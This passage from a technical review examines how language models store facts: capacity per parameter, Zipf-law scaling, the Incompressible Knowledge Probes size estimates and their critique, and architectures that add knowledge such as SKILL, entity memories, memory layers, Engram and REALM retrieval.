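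For a question-answering model, 2 bits is the more relevant figure because it measures facts the model can give in answer to a question. It is still optimistic for a model trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to be learned. The model's capacity for the useful facts in the remaining eighth, with 100 exposures to each, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, apparently because the model learned which passages to favour. Capacity did not fall when the other seven-eighths repeated the same few facts.

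### Real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts instead. Most came from a table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could recall at least 95%. Capacity again grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting embeddings, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

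They found the same pattern with Wikidata, a public database that then held about 15 billion facts. By extrapolating, they estimated that memorising all of it would take about 1,000 billion parameters, or about 67 per fact, if the model saw every fact 100 times. That is more than 3,000 times the size of their largest model, so the estimate is a rough guide at best.

This estimate of the parameters needed may also be too high. Capacity in these experiments kept rising until about 1,000 passes through the data, so a model trained for longer would need fewer parameters. But ordinary pre-training usually passes over its text only about once, and with fewer than about 35 passes, Lu and colleagues' models recalled almost nothing accurately. Some published models now have over a trillion parameters, but most of the facts in Wikidata probably don't appear 100 times in their training text.

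Models also store related facts wastefully. Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's representative and to name the company from its representative. Learning both took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. Facts that could be derived from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took about as much capacity as unrelated facts. The model saved capacity only when the related facts were about the same company and had the same form, such as a company's type and the code for that type.

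### A challenge to the straight line

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argued in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers had trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They generated random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall them all. They trained each model for up to 40,000 passes over the facts and used an automatic search to choose the training settings. Across 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts. The attention and feed-forward layers therefore need only about (log F)² parameters for F facts, far fewer than if the parameter count grew linearly with F.

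That count omits the embedding table, which has a vector for every person, place or relation and so grows with the number of facts. Any estimate of how much a whole model can store has to include it. Random facts don't compress, and a parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so the total number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of random facts, however well a model is trained. Basareh and colleagues' result shows that some parts of a model can handle many more facts than their size would suggest. It doesn't show that a whole model could avoid this proportional growth, and their largest set of facts is tiny compared with Wikidata.

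### What 11 billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, T5-11B could store 22 billion bits, or 2.75 gigabytes. At 1 bit it could store about 1.4 gigabytes, and at 3.6 bits about 5 gigabytes. T5-Base could store 55 megabytes at 2 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The estimate is loose because it rests on a count of 20.5 billion words and a guess at how much knowledge those words contain. If it is even roughly right, T5-11B has room for everything in Wikipedia. Yet by strict marking, the model correctly answered only a third of the questions in Natural Questions, whose answers all come from Wikipedia.

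Lack of space alone therefore can't explain the wrong answers. Even T5-Base could easily hold the test's 3,610 answers. But T5 learned from web pages full of other material, in which many of the relevant facts appear only a few times, and it needs some of its parameters for grammar and the other things a language model does.

### Why fifty times the capacity adds so few points

If capacity is proportional to size, T5-11B can hold fifty times as many facts as T5-Base. Its TriviaQA score is only 1.7 times as high. The usual explanation is that a few facts come up constantly and most very rarely, both in the training text and in people's questions.

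A simple model shows how this works. Rank all facts by how often texts mention them, and suppose that the second is mentioned half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that a language model learns the K most common facts out of F, and that people ask about facts as often as texts mention them. The expected score is then

score = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/F)

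Each of these sums grows like a logarithm. With a billion facts in total, a model that knows the top million would score 68%. Knowing twice as many would raise the score to 71%, and knowing fifty times as many would raise it to 86%, a gain of 18 points. That is close to the 21 points T5 gained on TriviaQA, but the match is partly coincidence, because actual questions don't follow mentions so neatly and T5's scores are much lower. The gain per doubling is constant only for this curve. If mentions fell off more steeply, each doubling would add less than the one before.

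*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) also links the slow rise in scores to Zipf's law. As evidence, it cites a 2023 study of BLOOM, a family of open models, by Kandpal and colleagues. They found that accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and this relationship accounted for 98% of the variation between models.

Other experiments support the idea that rare facts are the ones a model fails to learn. One example is the effect of cutting exposures from 1,000 to 100 in the biography experiments. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on facts with different frequencies, it learned the frequent ones better, and facts it saw later could overwrite earlier ones. A fact that appears only a few times in pre-training is easily lost this way.

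Recall depends on how often the training text states a particular fact, which can be rare even when its subject is famous. Li compared how well models recalled the names of places and institutions with how well they recalled their founding years. Models got 30% of names and 26% of years right for obscure ones, and 73% of names but only 47% of years for prominent ones. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but few of them mention when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, perhaps because bibliographies are full of dates, and worse on those of towns. Li didn't count mentions in the training text, so the explanation based on frequency is an inference.

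### A test built from obscure facts

T5's four sizes are too few to show whether the pattern holds for larger and newer models. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and later revised, covers a much wider range. Its main purpose is to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The idea is that a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact, such as the year a town was founded, so it needs parameters to store that fact.

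The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to extremely obscure ones. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the easiest tiers. Another 557 came from Wikidata, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one associated work, institution or colleague. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand. Li used six reference models of increasing ability to assign the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer.

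| Tier | Reference model | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Architect of the Sydney Opera House (Jørn Utzon) | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the Enigma Variations (Edward Elgar) | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings (1066) | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) | 29.7 points |
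| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) | 2.2 points |

In the revised version, a model gets a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, with half a point for some partial answers about researchers. Its overall score is the average of the seven tiers. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes are public, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

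score = 24.2% + 15.9 points × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

On this line, a model with 1 billion parameters scores 24%, one with 10 billion scores 40%, and one with 100 billion scores 56%. The fit has an R² of 0.91, so model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

The gain works out to 4.8 points per doubling, more than T5 gained on any of its three tests. But the table shows that the same increase in parameters adds nearly 30 points in tier 4 and about 2 in tier 7. Very small models already answer most of tier 1, and even the largest miss most of tier 7. The size of the gain therefore depends on the mix of questions, which makes it hard to judge premise 2 from scores alone.

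Li uses the same line to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its score. A score of 56% suggests 100 billion parameters, but the 90% prediction interval runs from about 31 billion to 320 billion, a factor of 3.2 in each direction. He tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from a line fitted to the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

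### How far to trust the calibration

In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reported two serious faults in the first version of the test. When they reran Li's code, they found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that it did not. Wrong answers lost a point in that version, so raising the scores to zero helped small models, which tend to guess. This made the line flatter and the size estimates for the best models larger. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, often because several researchers had the same name. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

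Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the models used for the fit. The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Estimates in this range are partly extrapolation, because only two of the open models used for the fit, not counting their near relatives, clearly have a trillion parameters or more.

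Refusals are a separate problem, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. If the gap in scores were due to size alone, Sonnet 4 would be about 22 times smaller. Li thinks most of the gap reflects a greater tendency to refuse, so he treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Penalising wrong answers would favour cautious models, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary. A penalty of two points raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

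The choice of questions also helps produce the straight line. The reference models for tiers 1 to 5 run from 0.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, or 3.3 tenfold increases. The tiers are defined so that the smallest model passes one and the largest passes five. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, so this design alone implies a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 15.9 in the fit. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. He took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous, which may often be true, but the filter also removes cases where the larger model really does know less.

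The design doesn't explain all of the relationship, since most of the 93 models were not used to assign the tiers and still fall near the line. Size also accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Li didn't write, though only ten open models had published scores. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires much more reasoning, the figure was 52% across 30 models.

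However, the fit of 0.91 may be somewhat inflated, because Li excluded models that refused unusually often or seemed to have been damaged by later training. In his separate test for change over time, which used 100 open models, size accounted for only 82% of the variation. Larger models have often had more training text as well, and the line doesn't separate the two effects. It is good evidence that larger models tend to know more obscure facts, but weaker evidence for how much of the gain comes from parameters alone.

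### Total and active parameters

Many recent models don't use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects one or a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters, meaning all those it stores, or as its active parameters, meaning those it uses for one token.

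Total parameter count predicts a mixture-of-experts model's factual recall better than active parameter count does. Among the 41 such models in Li's revised test, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Li also found that these models scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary models with the same total.

Sturb and LawrenceC argued that the contrast was partly an artefact, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range tends to lower R². They preferred to compare the typical error in estimating size from the score, which in the first version was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters. But a narrow range also limits how far wrong an estimate can be, so this comparison may understate the difference.

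Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is more convincing because the models learned from the same biographies. They built models with 32 experts in each layer, which use only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Capacity per total parameter fell by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1.5 after 100, whereas it should have fallen about elevenfold if only active parameters mattered. Nearly all the experts' parameters were therefore storing facts, including those not used for a given token.

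T5 has no experts, so its total and active parameter counts are the same. For newer models, the choice of count can change which model looks more efficient. A mixture-of-experts model will seem to recall many facts for its size if only its active parameters are counted, but it needs all its experts to recall that many.

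## Adding knowledge inside the model

Developers can add facts to a model without enlarging every part of it. They can train it on a task that focuses on facts, attach a memory with a vector for each person or place, or add a huge table from which the model reads a few rows at a time. The training task adds no parameters. Memories and tables can add billions, but the model uses only a small share of them for any one question, so how efficient they are depends on whether one counts all the stored parameters or only those used.

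### Training tasks that add no parameters

T5's usual training hides tokens at random. In "Roosevelt was born in January 1882", the hidden words might be "was born in", which a model can restore without knowing anything about Roosevelt. Salient span masking hides names and dates instead. A tagging program finds them in Wikipedia sentences, the training program removes one, and the model has to fill it in. The loss then depends mostly on whether the model knows the fact.

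Salient span masking comes from REALM, a 2020 Google model with a search component, and Roberts and colleagues applied it to T5. It raised T5-11B's score on the public TriviaQA questions from 42.3% to 51.0% according to *Knowledge Prompts* (dos Santos, Dong and colleagues, 2022), or 53.3% according to *Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020). Even the lower figure is a gain of almost nine points. A plain T5 would need roughly five times as many parameters to match it, if the trend between 3B and 11B continued. The Wikipedia text alone doesn't explain the gain, since extra training on Wikipedia with random gaps had hardly changed T5's scores. The method requires some additional training, once, but the finished model needs no more storage or computation per question.

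In *SKILL*, Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained T5 on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, Wikidata contains the triple (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or). The model receives "Pulp Fiction, award received" followed by a gap, and has to produce "Palme d'Or". Other examples leave out the subject instead, but none leave out the relation.

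Half of the training examples were triples, from a set of 35.7 million. The other half were ordinary web text, which was there to keep the model from getting worse at language in general. Web text might raise the scores by itself, so Moiseev and colleagues also trained control models on the same amount of it without any triples. They used the T5.1.1 series, whose three sizes here have about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters. These are the exact-match scores on the test questions:

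| Model | FreebaseQA | WikiHop | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.6 | 18.4 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| Base, more web text | 28.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Base, SKILL | 28.4 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Large | 32.9 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 27.2 |
| Large, more web text | 34.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 28.2 |
| Large, SKILL | 35.3 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 27.9 |
| 11B | 45.0 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| 11B, more web text | 44.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 31.1 |
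| 11B, SKILL | 47.3 | 27.7 | 43.5 | 32.7 |

Wikidata triples can answer most of the questions in FreebaseQA and WikiHop, and SKILL did best on both at every model size. TriviaQA and Natural Questions aren't tied to Wikidata in this way. SKILL made little difference there, and T5-Large did slightly better with web text alone. Moiseev and colleagues also tried writing the same facts as sentences, which worked about as well as bare triples.

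The SKILL paper concludes that larger models gain more from the method. Its comparison with models trained on extra web text exaggerates this, because that text helped the two smaller models but harmed the largest. On WikiHop, SKILL's lead over the web-text control is 0.9 points for Base, 1.9 for Large and 5.4 for 11B. If SKILL is instead compared at each size with either the control or the original model, whichever scored higher, its lead for 11B falls to 2.9 points. That is still the largest of the three, even though the 11B model was trained for a fifth as many steps as the others.

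Moiseev and colleagues think smaller models lack the room for 35.7 million triples. That is plausible, because at the 67 parameters per fact that Lu and colleagues estimated for Wikidata, storing them would take about 2.4 billion parameters. But Base and Large were also trained for only about seven passes over the triples, far fewer than models in the storage experiments needed for accurate recall. A smaller knowledge graph removes both obstacles. Moiseev and colleagues trained T5-Large on 134,741 triples about films for about 380 passes. Its score on questions that a single triple can answer rose from 24.5% to 71.5%, but its score on questions that require combining two or three triples rose by only about one point.

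In *There is No Big Brother or Small Brother*, Agarwal, Gawade and colleagues (2023) drew the opposite conclusion, that size is "inconsequential" once a model has received knowledge through training on triples. They trained T5-Small (60 million parameters), T5-Base, T5-Large and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM to complete triples, then fine-tuned each on questions. The three T5 models answered 70.3%, 70.9% and 70.1% of questions about aircraft accidents correctly.

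Agarwal and colleagues' results don't support such a general claim. They report no scores for the same models without the triples, so we can't tell whether the triples closed a gap between small and large models or whether no gap existed. The models were trained on 367,304 accident questions generated from 90 templates, which may leave little room for a larger model to do better. On the other two question sets, T5-Large beat T5-Small by 23.7% to 21.4% and by 26.3% to 22.3%. They also relied on a statistical test that usually found no difference, which doesn't show that the models are equal.

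One of those sets consists of the same kind of single-triple film questions that SKILL used. T5-Large scored 23.7% on it after training on triples, close to the 24.5% that SKILL reported for T5-Large without that training. The two papers marked answers slightly differently, but the similar scores suggest that the models may have performed alike on films because none of them had learned much from the triples. SKILL is better evidence on size because it includes controls at each size.

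*KILM* (Xu, Namazifar and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach with a different training task. It continued a model's training by having it fill in information about entities (people, places and other named things). With no added parameters, the model did better than models 30 times its size at working out which entity a name refers to. However, that skill is narrow and close to what the training task teaches.

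### A memory with a vector for each entity

A plain language model has to identify Charles Darwin from the tokens "Charles" and "Darwin", which also occur in the names of a river and a city. Févry and colleagues' model, Entities as Experts, has a separate vector for each of a million entities in Wikipedia, and it can use Darwin's vector wherever a text mentions him. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model, so they come to reflect the contexts in which each entity appears.

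The model has 12 ordinary layers of the same size as those in BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018, with the memory between the fourth and the fifth. It handles a mention in four steps:

1. After four layers, the model labels each token as the beginning of a mention, the inside of one, or neither.
2. It combines the vectors of the mention's first and last tokens into a query, h, of 256 numbers.
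3. It compares h with the entity vectors and takes the 100 that match best.
4. It averages those 100, giving the best matches the most weight, and adds the result to the vector of the mention's first token. The remaining eight layers then process the text.

If e₁, e₂ and so on are the selected entity vectors, the weight of entity j is

wⱼ = exp(eⱼ · h) / (exp(e₁ · h) + … + exp(e₁₀₀ · h))

where eⱼ · h is the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. If Darwin's vector matches far better than the others, the average is almost exactly Darwin's vector.

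Févry and colleagues trained the model on 32 million short Wikipedia passages, using the sum of three losses. The first penalises wrong labels for where mentions begin and end. The second uses Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which identify the entity behind a mention, and penalises the model when its query lies closer to the vectors of other entities than to that entity's vector. Only about 12% of mentions have such a link, so the model had to learn to use its memory for the rest without a label for the right entity. For the third loss, the training program hid a fifth of the mentions and the model had to restore the missing words, much as in salient span masking.

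The model has 367 million parameters, 256 million of them in the entity vectors. For each mention it averages 100 vectors, or 25,600 numbers, which is 0.01% of the memory. It scores 43.2% on TriviaQA with 100 vectors, 43.1% with ten and 40.1% with one. Finding the best matches means comparing h with all million vectors, which takes 256 million multiplications per mention, about three times what the 12 layers need to process one token. Fast approximate search could avoid most of these multiplications. Févry and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 but left it for later work.

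To measure the memory's contribution, Févry and colleagues trained a control on the same data with the same losses. The control also had a million entity vectors, but used them only at the end, to choose an entity as its answer. It scored 37.7% on TriviaQA and 33.4% on WebQuestions, while the full model scored 43.2% and 39.0%. The two models differ by only about a million parameters, so the gain of more than five points came from giving the later layers access to the entity vectors. The full model also narrowly outscored the plain T5-11B on TriviaQA, though those two models answer questions in different ways.

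Because the model answers by choosing an entity, it cannot answer the 15% of TriviaQA questions whose answers Févry and colleagues could not match to one. It does much worse when the answer is an entity that Wikipedia mentions fewer than a hundred times, and it has no vector for entities that appeared after training. Matching a name in the question to the wrong entity can also produce a wrong answer. When asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason, the model matched the name to the Jason of Greek myth and answered Icarus. Widening each vector from 256 to 512 numbers raised the parameter count to 623 million and the TriviaQA score to 45.7%, but slightly lowered the WebQuestions score.

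dos Santos and colleagues added an entity memory to a model that already existed. They made a "knowledge prompt" for each of 1.1 million entities in Wikidata. A knowledge prompt is a learned input that goes in alongside the token vectors of the text, as if it were an extra word. To train the prompt for Germany, they gave T5 the prompt and the words "Germany capital" followed by a gap, and adjusted the prompt, but none of T5's own parameters, until T5 produced "Berlin". They went through 23 million triples up to 200 times. At question time, separate software identifies the entities in the question, and the system looks up their prompts. A developer can correct one entity by retraining its prompt and leaving the others alone.

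The scores without and with knowledge prompts were:

| Test | T5-Small | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (how two entities are related) | 64.3 → 66.1 | 68.3 → 70.0 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| TriviaQA (official test) | 21.4 → 23.8 | 27.1 → 28.1 | 32.0 → 32.5 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 60.2 → 61.4 | 61.3 → 63.4 | 63.0 → 65.2 |
| Entity Questions (simple facts about one entity) | 23.6 → 30.8 | 25.4 → 33.1 | 26.7 → 33.9 |

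On TACRED the gain shrinks from 1.8 points for Small to 1.7 for Base and 0.7 for Large, and on TriviaQA it shrinks from 2.4 to 0.5, perhaps because larger models already know more of what the prompts contain. But the prompts don't always help small models more. The gain on FEVER grows with size, and on Entity Questions it stays above seven points at every size. The questions in Entity Questions ask for facts that a single triple can state, often about obscure entities, and even T5-Large seems not to know most of them. How much a larger model gains seems to depend on whether it has already learned the facts in the test.

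T5-Small with knowledge prompts also beats plain T5-Large on Entity Questions, by 30.8% to 26.7%, with less than a tenth of the parameters, not counting the memory that stores the prompts. That memory is probably much larger than T5-Small. If each prompt is one vector of 512 numbers, the same width as T5-Small's token vectors, then the 1.1 million prompts contain 563 million numbers, more than nine times T5-Small's parameter count. The model and prompts together would have about 620 million, not far below T5-Large's 770 million.

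### Large tables that the model reads sparsely

Newer designs no longer tie the memory to named entities, and they make it much larger. In a plain model, adding parameters increases the arithmetic for every token. A model that reads only a few rows of a memory table for each token can, like a mixture-of-experts model, store many times more parameters with almost no extra arithmetic per token.

A memory layer contains a long list of key-value pairs, and the model learns both the keys and the values as vectors in training. For each token, the layer forms a query, finds the keys that match it best and averages their values. Entities as Experts uses entity vectors in much the same way, but a memory layer does this for every token, not just for names, and nobody decides what each pair represents.

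Comparing a query with millions of keys would take too long. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves combine into 1,048,576 complete keys. The layer splits the query in two, compares each half with the 1,024 corresponding half-keys, and keeps the best few from each set. The best complete key must be a combination of these, so 2,048 short comparisons replace more than a million long ones. A 12-layer model with one such memory did better than a 24-layer model without one and ran about twice as fast.

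Five years later, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta scaled this up in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). They replaced three of a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with memory layers that share one set of keys and values. They trained each model that had 1.3 billion base parameters on a trillion tokens. The plain Llama 2 model in the last row used twice as many tokens and about ten times the training compute.

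| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory, 16 million values | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
| Memory, 64 million values | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2, plain | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The TriviaQA scores here give partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer, so they are not comparable with T5's. The memory model beat the mixture of experts by 11 points on TriviaQA at about equal compute per token and equal total parameters. Its real advantage may be smaller, because this mixture of experts did worse than even the plain model, and Berges and colleagues trained it with one rule for choosing experts and tested it with another.

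The largest memory model came close to Llama 2 on TriviaQA with a tenth of the training compute but about twenty times as many parameters, so whether it is efficient depends on the measure. The last quadrupling of the memory added 103 billion parameters but raised scores by only 0.6 points on Natural Questions and 3.5 on TriviaQA. Memory also helped less when the base model was larger. After training on a trillion tokens, a model with 8 billion base parameters scored 63.6% on TriviaQA without a memory and 68.2% with 64 billion parameters of memory.

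Memory layers do little arithmetic, but they can still be slow because most of their running time goes to moving values out of the chip's memory, which ordinary software does slowly. Berges and colleagues wrote their own code for this step and made it six times faster, but they say such layers need considerable further work to be efficient enough for large-scale use.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a simpler lookup in a design called Engram. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that a plain model spends several layers recognising a fixed phrase. In one earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model's representation of the final token meant only a country in the first three layers, then a royal title in the next two, and identified Diana only in the sixth. Engram instead uses the words to look up a stored vector directly.

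For each token, Engram takes the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens and uses hash functions, which are fixed calculations, to turn each phrase into row numbers in a table. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight functions for each phrase length and joins the 16 rows it finds. It then compares the result with the model's representation of the text so far. If the two fit poorly, for example because a phrase has another meaning in this context, Engram multiplies the result by a number near zero before adding it to the model.

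Cheng and colleagues compared four models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Each has 3.8 billion active parameters, so they all use about the same compute per token. In one model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. Another model has an Engram table with 18.5 billion parameters.

| | Plain | Mixture of experts | Engram | Larger Engram |
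|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The comparison between the two models with 26.7 billion parameters is unusually well controlled, because they match in total parameters, active parameters and training text. Engram scores higher on all three tests, but by only 1.9 points on TriviaQA. Most of the improvement over the plain model came from adding experts. The larger gain was in reasoning, which a store of phrases might not be expected to help. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookup frees the early layers for other work. They found that the fifth layer of the Engram model was most similar to roughly the twelfth layer of the model without Engram.

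With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test. The model had always used the table in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing it. Even so, the difference between the tests suggests that the table stored many facts. Since the model with only experts scored almost as high on TriviaQA, these seem to be mostly facts that experts would otherwise have stored.

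Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. Ordinary memory is much cheaper than memory on the graphics processor. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed text generation by only 2.8% in a plain model with 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that table takes up 200 gigabytes.

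The best share of a model's parameters to put in tables is unsettled. Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss when 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters were in the table and the rest in experts. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters and uses between 2.9 and 4.5 billion per token. Similar tables hold 31.4 billion of its parameters, about half of the inactive ones.

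Apple's approach fetches parameters once per question. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents by subject into 16 groups, then kept splitting each group into 16 until they had four levels. In their main design, each group at the first three levels has its own block of parameters, with smaller blocks for narrower subjects. The system matches a question to a broad group and then to narrower ones, and adds their blocks to the model's feed-forward layers. Training selects blocks for each document in the same way, so documents on other subjects rarely overwrite a narrow block, which should help the model keep rare facts.

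Pouransari and colleagues measured the average score on seven tests that call for specific knowledge, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model with 160 million parameters scored 34.1%. With 18 million more, fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, it scored 40.3%, nearly as high as a plain model with 410 million parameters (40.9%). As a control, they gave the small model a fixed block of 18 million parameters, with the same additional training, and it scored 35.7%. Choosing the block to suit the question therefore added 4.6 points. It added 4.1 points for a model with 410 million parameters and 3.6 for one with 1.4 billion, though the bank for the largest model was smaller in proportion.

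The effect was strongest for rare facts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without the memory and 83% with it on the atomic numbers of the elements that the training text mentions least. Training the 160-million-parameter model together with its bank took less than 1.7 times the compute of training that model alone. With the bank in ordinary memory, a 40-token answer took 5% longer and a 20-token answer took 11% longer. The percentage is higher for the shorter answer because fetching the blocks takes the same time regardless of answer length. However, the small model and its bank together store more than ten times as many parameters as the plain model they roughly match.

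### How much of a plain model a table replaces

A table's value can be expressed as equivalent size, the number of parameters a plain model would need to reach the same loss. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured this for Chorus, a design that, like Engram, looks up the last two or three tokens in hashed tables. Kocur trained models with 16 million to 349 million parameters and roughly doubled each one's parameter count by adding tables and the parts that connect them. The smallest then matched a plain model 1.34 times its size. From 107 million parameters upwards, the factor was only 1.16 to 1.20.

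Each added parameter therefore lowered the loss about as much as 0.3 ordinary parameters would have in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest. Making the tables bigger lowered the loss further, but by less per added parameter. A model with 47 million ordinary parameters and about a billion in its tables still had a higher loss than a plain model with 107 million. According to *Beyond N-gram* (2026), such tables yield less as they grow because most of the new rows belong to rare phrases and get too little training, and because additional tables tend to learn the same things as the existing ones.

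Kocur also found that the tables' advantage depends on how the learning rate is chosen. Finding the best rate separately for plain models and models with tables cut the advantage by 34 to 54%, compared with using one standard rate for both. Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every model when they looked for the best split between experts and tables, so those settings could account for part of the benefit they found.

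These figures come from small models trained on Polish texts printed before 1918, and may not hold for a model with billions of parameters. They also measure loss on all text, and tables might help more with facts than with text overall. Results on Kocur's quiz of historical facts were inconclusive. The tables clearly helped at 107 million parameters but not at 204 million, and the scores of two plain models could differ widely even when only their random starting points were different.

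The tables did better in computing time. Models with tables about as large as the rest of the model trained 3 to 11% faster than plain models with the same loss, although they had more parameters in total. Storing the tables at 4 bits per parameter after training changed the loss of the 47-million-parameter model by only 0.002, so a parameter in a table can take up much less space than one elsewhere in the model.

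## Retrieving knowledge from outside the model

A memory table stores facts using little compute, but the model still has to learn them during training, and nobody can read them in the table. A retrieval system keeps facts in ordinary text and searches it when a question arrives. Some of the largest claimed savings in parameters come from this approach, with ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one.

### How REALM learns to search

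REALM (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the Google model that introduced salient span masking, builds on the open-book system that Lee and colleagues made a year earlier. Both have about 330 million parameters and search some 13 million passages of Wikipedia, but REALM makes search part of pre-training, so that each time the model has to fill a gap in a sentence, it first looks for passages that might help.

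Let x be a question or a sentence with a gap, y the correct answer and z a passage. The probability that REALM gives to the answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z,x) × p(z|x), summed over all passages z

The retriever supplies p(z|x), the weight it gives to passage z for question x. The reader supplies p(y|z,x), the probability of answer y given the question and that passage. Suppose someone asks when Franklin Roosevelt was born. The retriever gives a weight of 0.6 to his biography and 0.4 to an article about Theodore Roosevelt, and the reader gives "1882" a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The overall probability of "1882" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

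As in the earlier system, the retriever compares a vector for the question with a vector for each passage. The dot product of the two is the relevance score, f(x,z), and

p(z|x) = exp f(x,z) / Σ exp f(x,z′), summed over all passages z′

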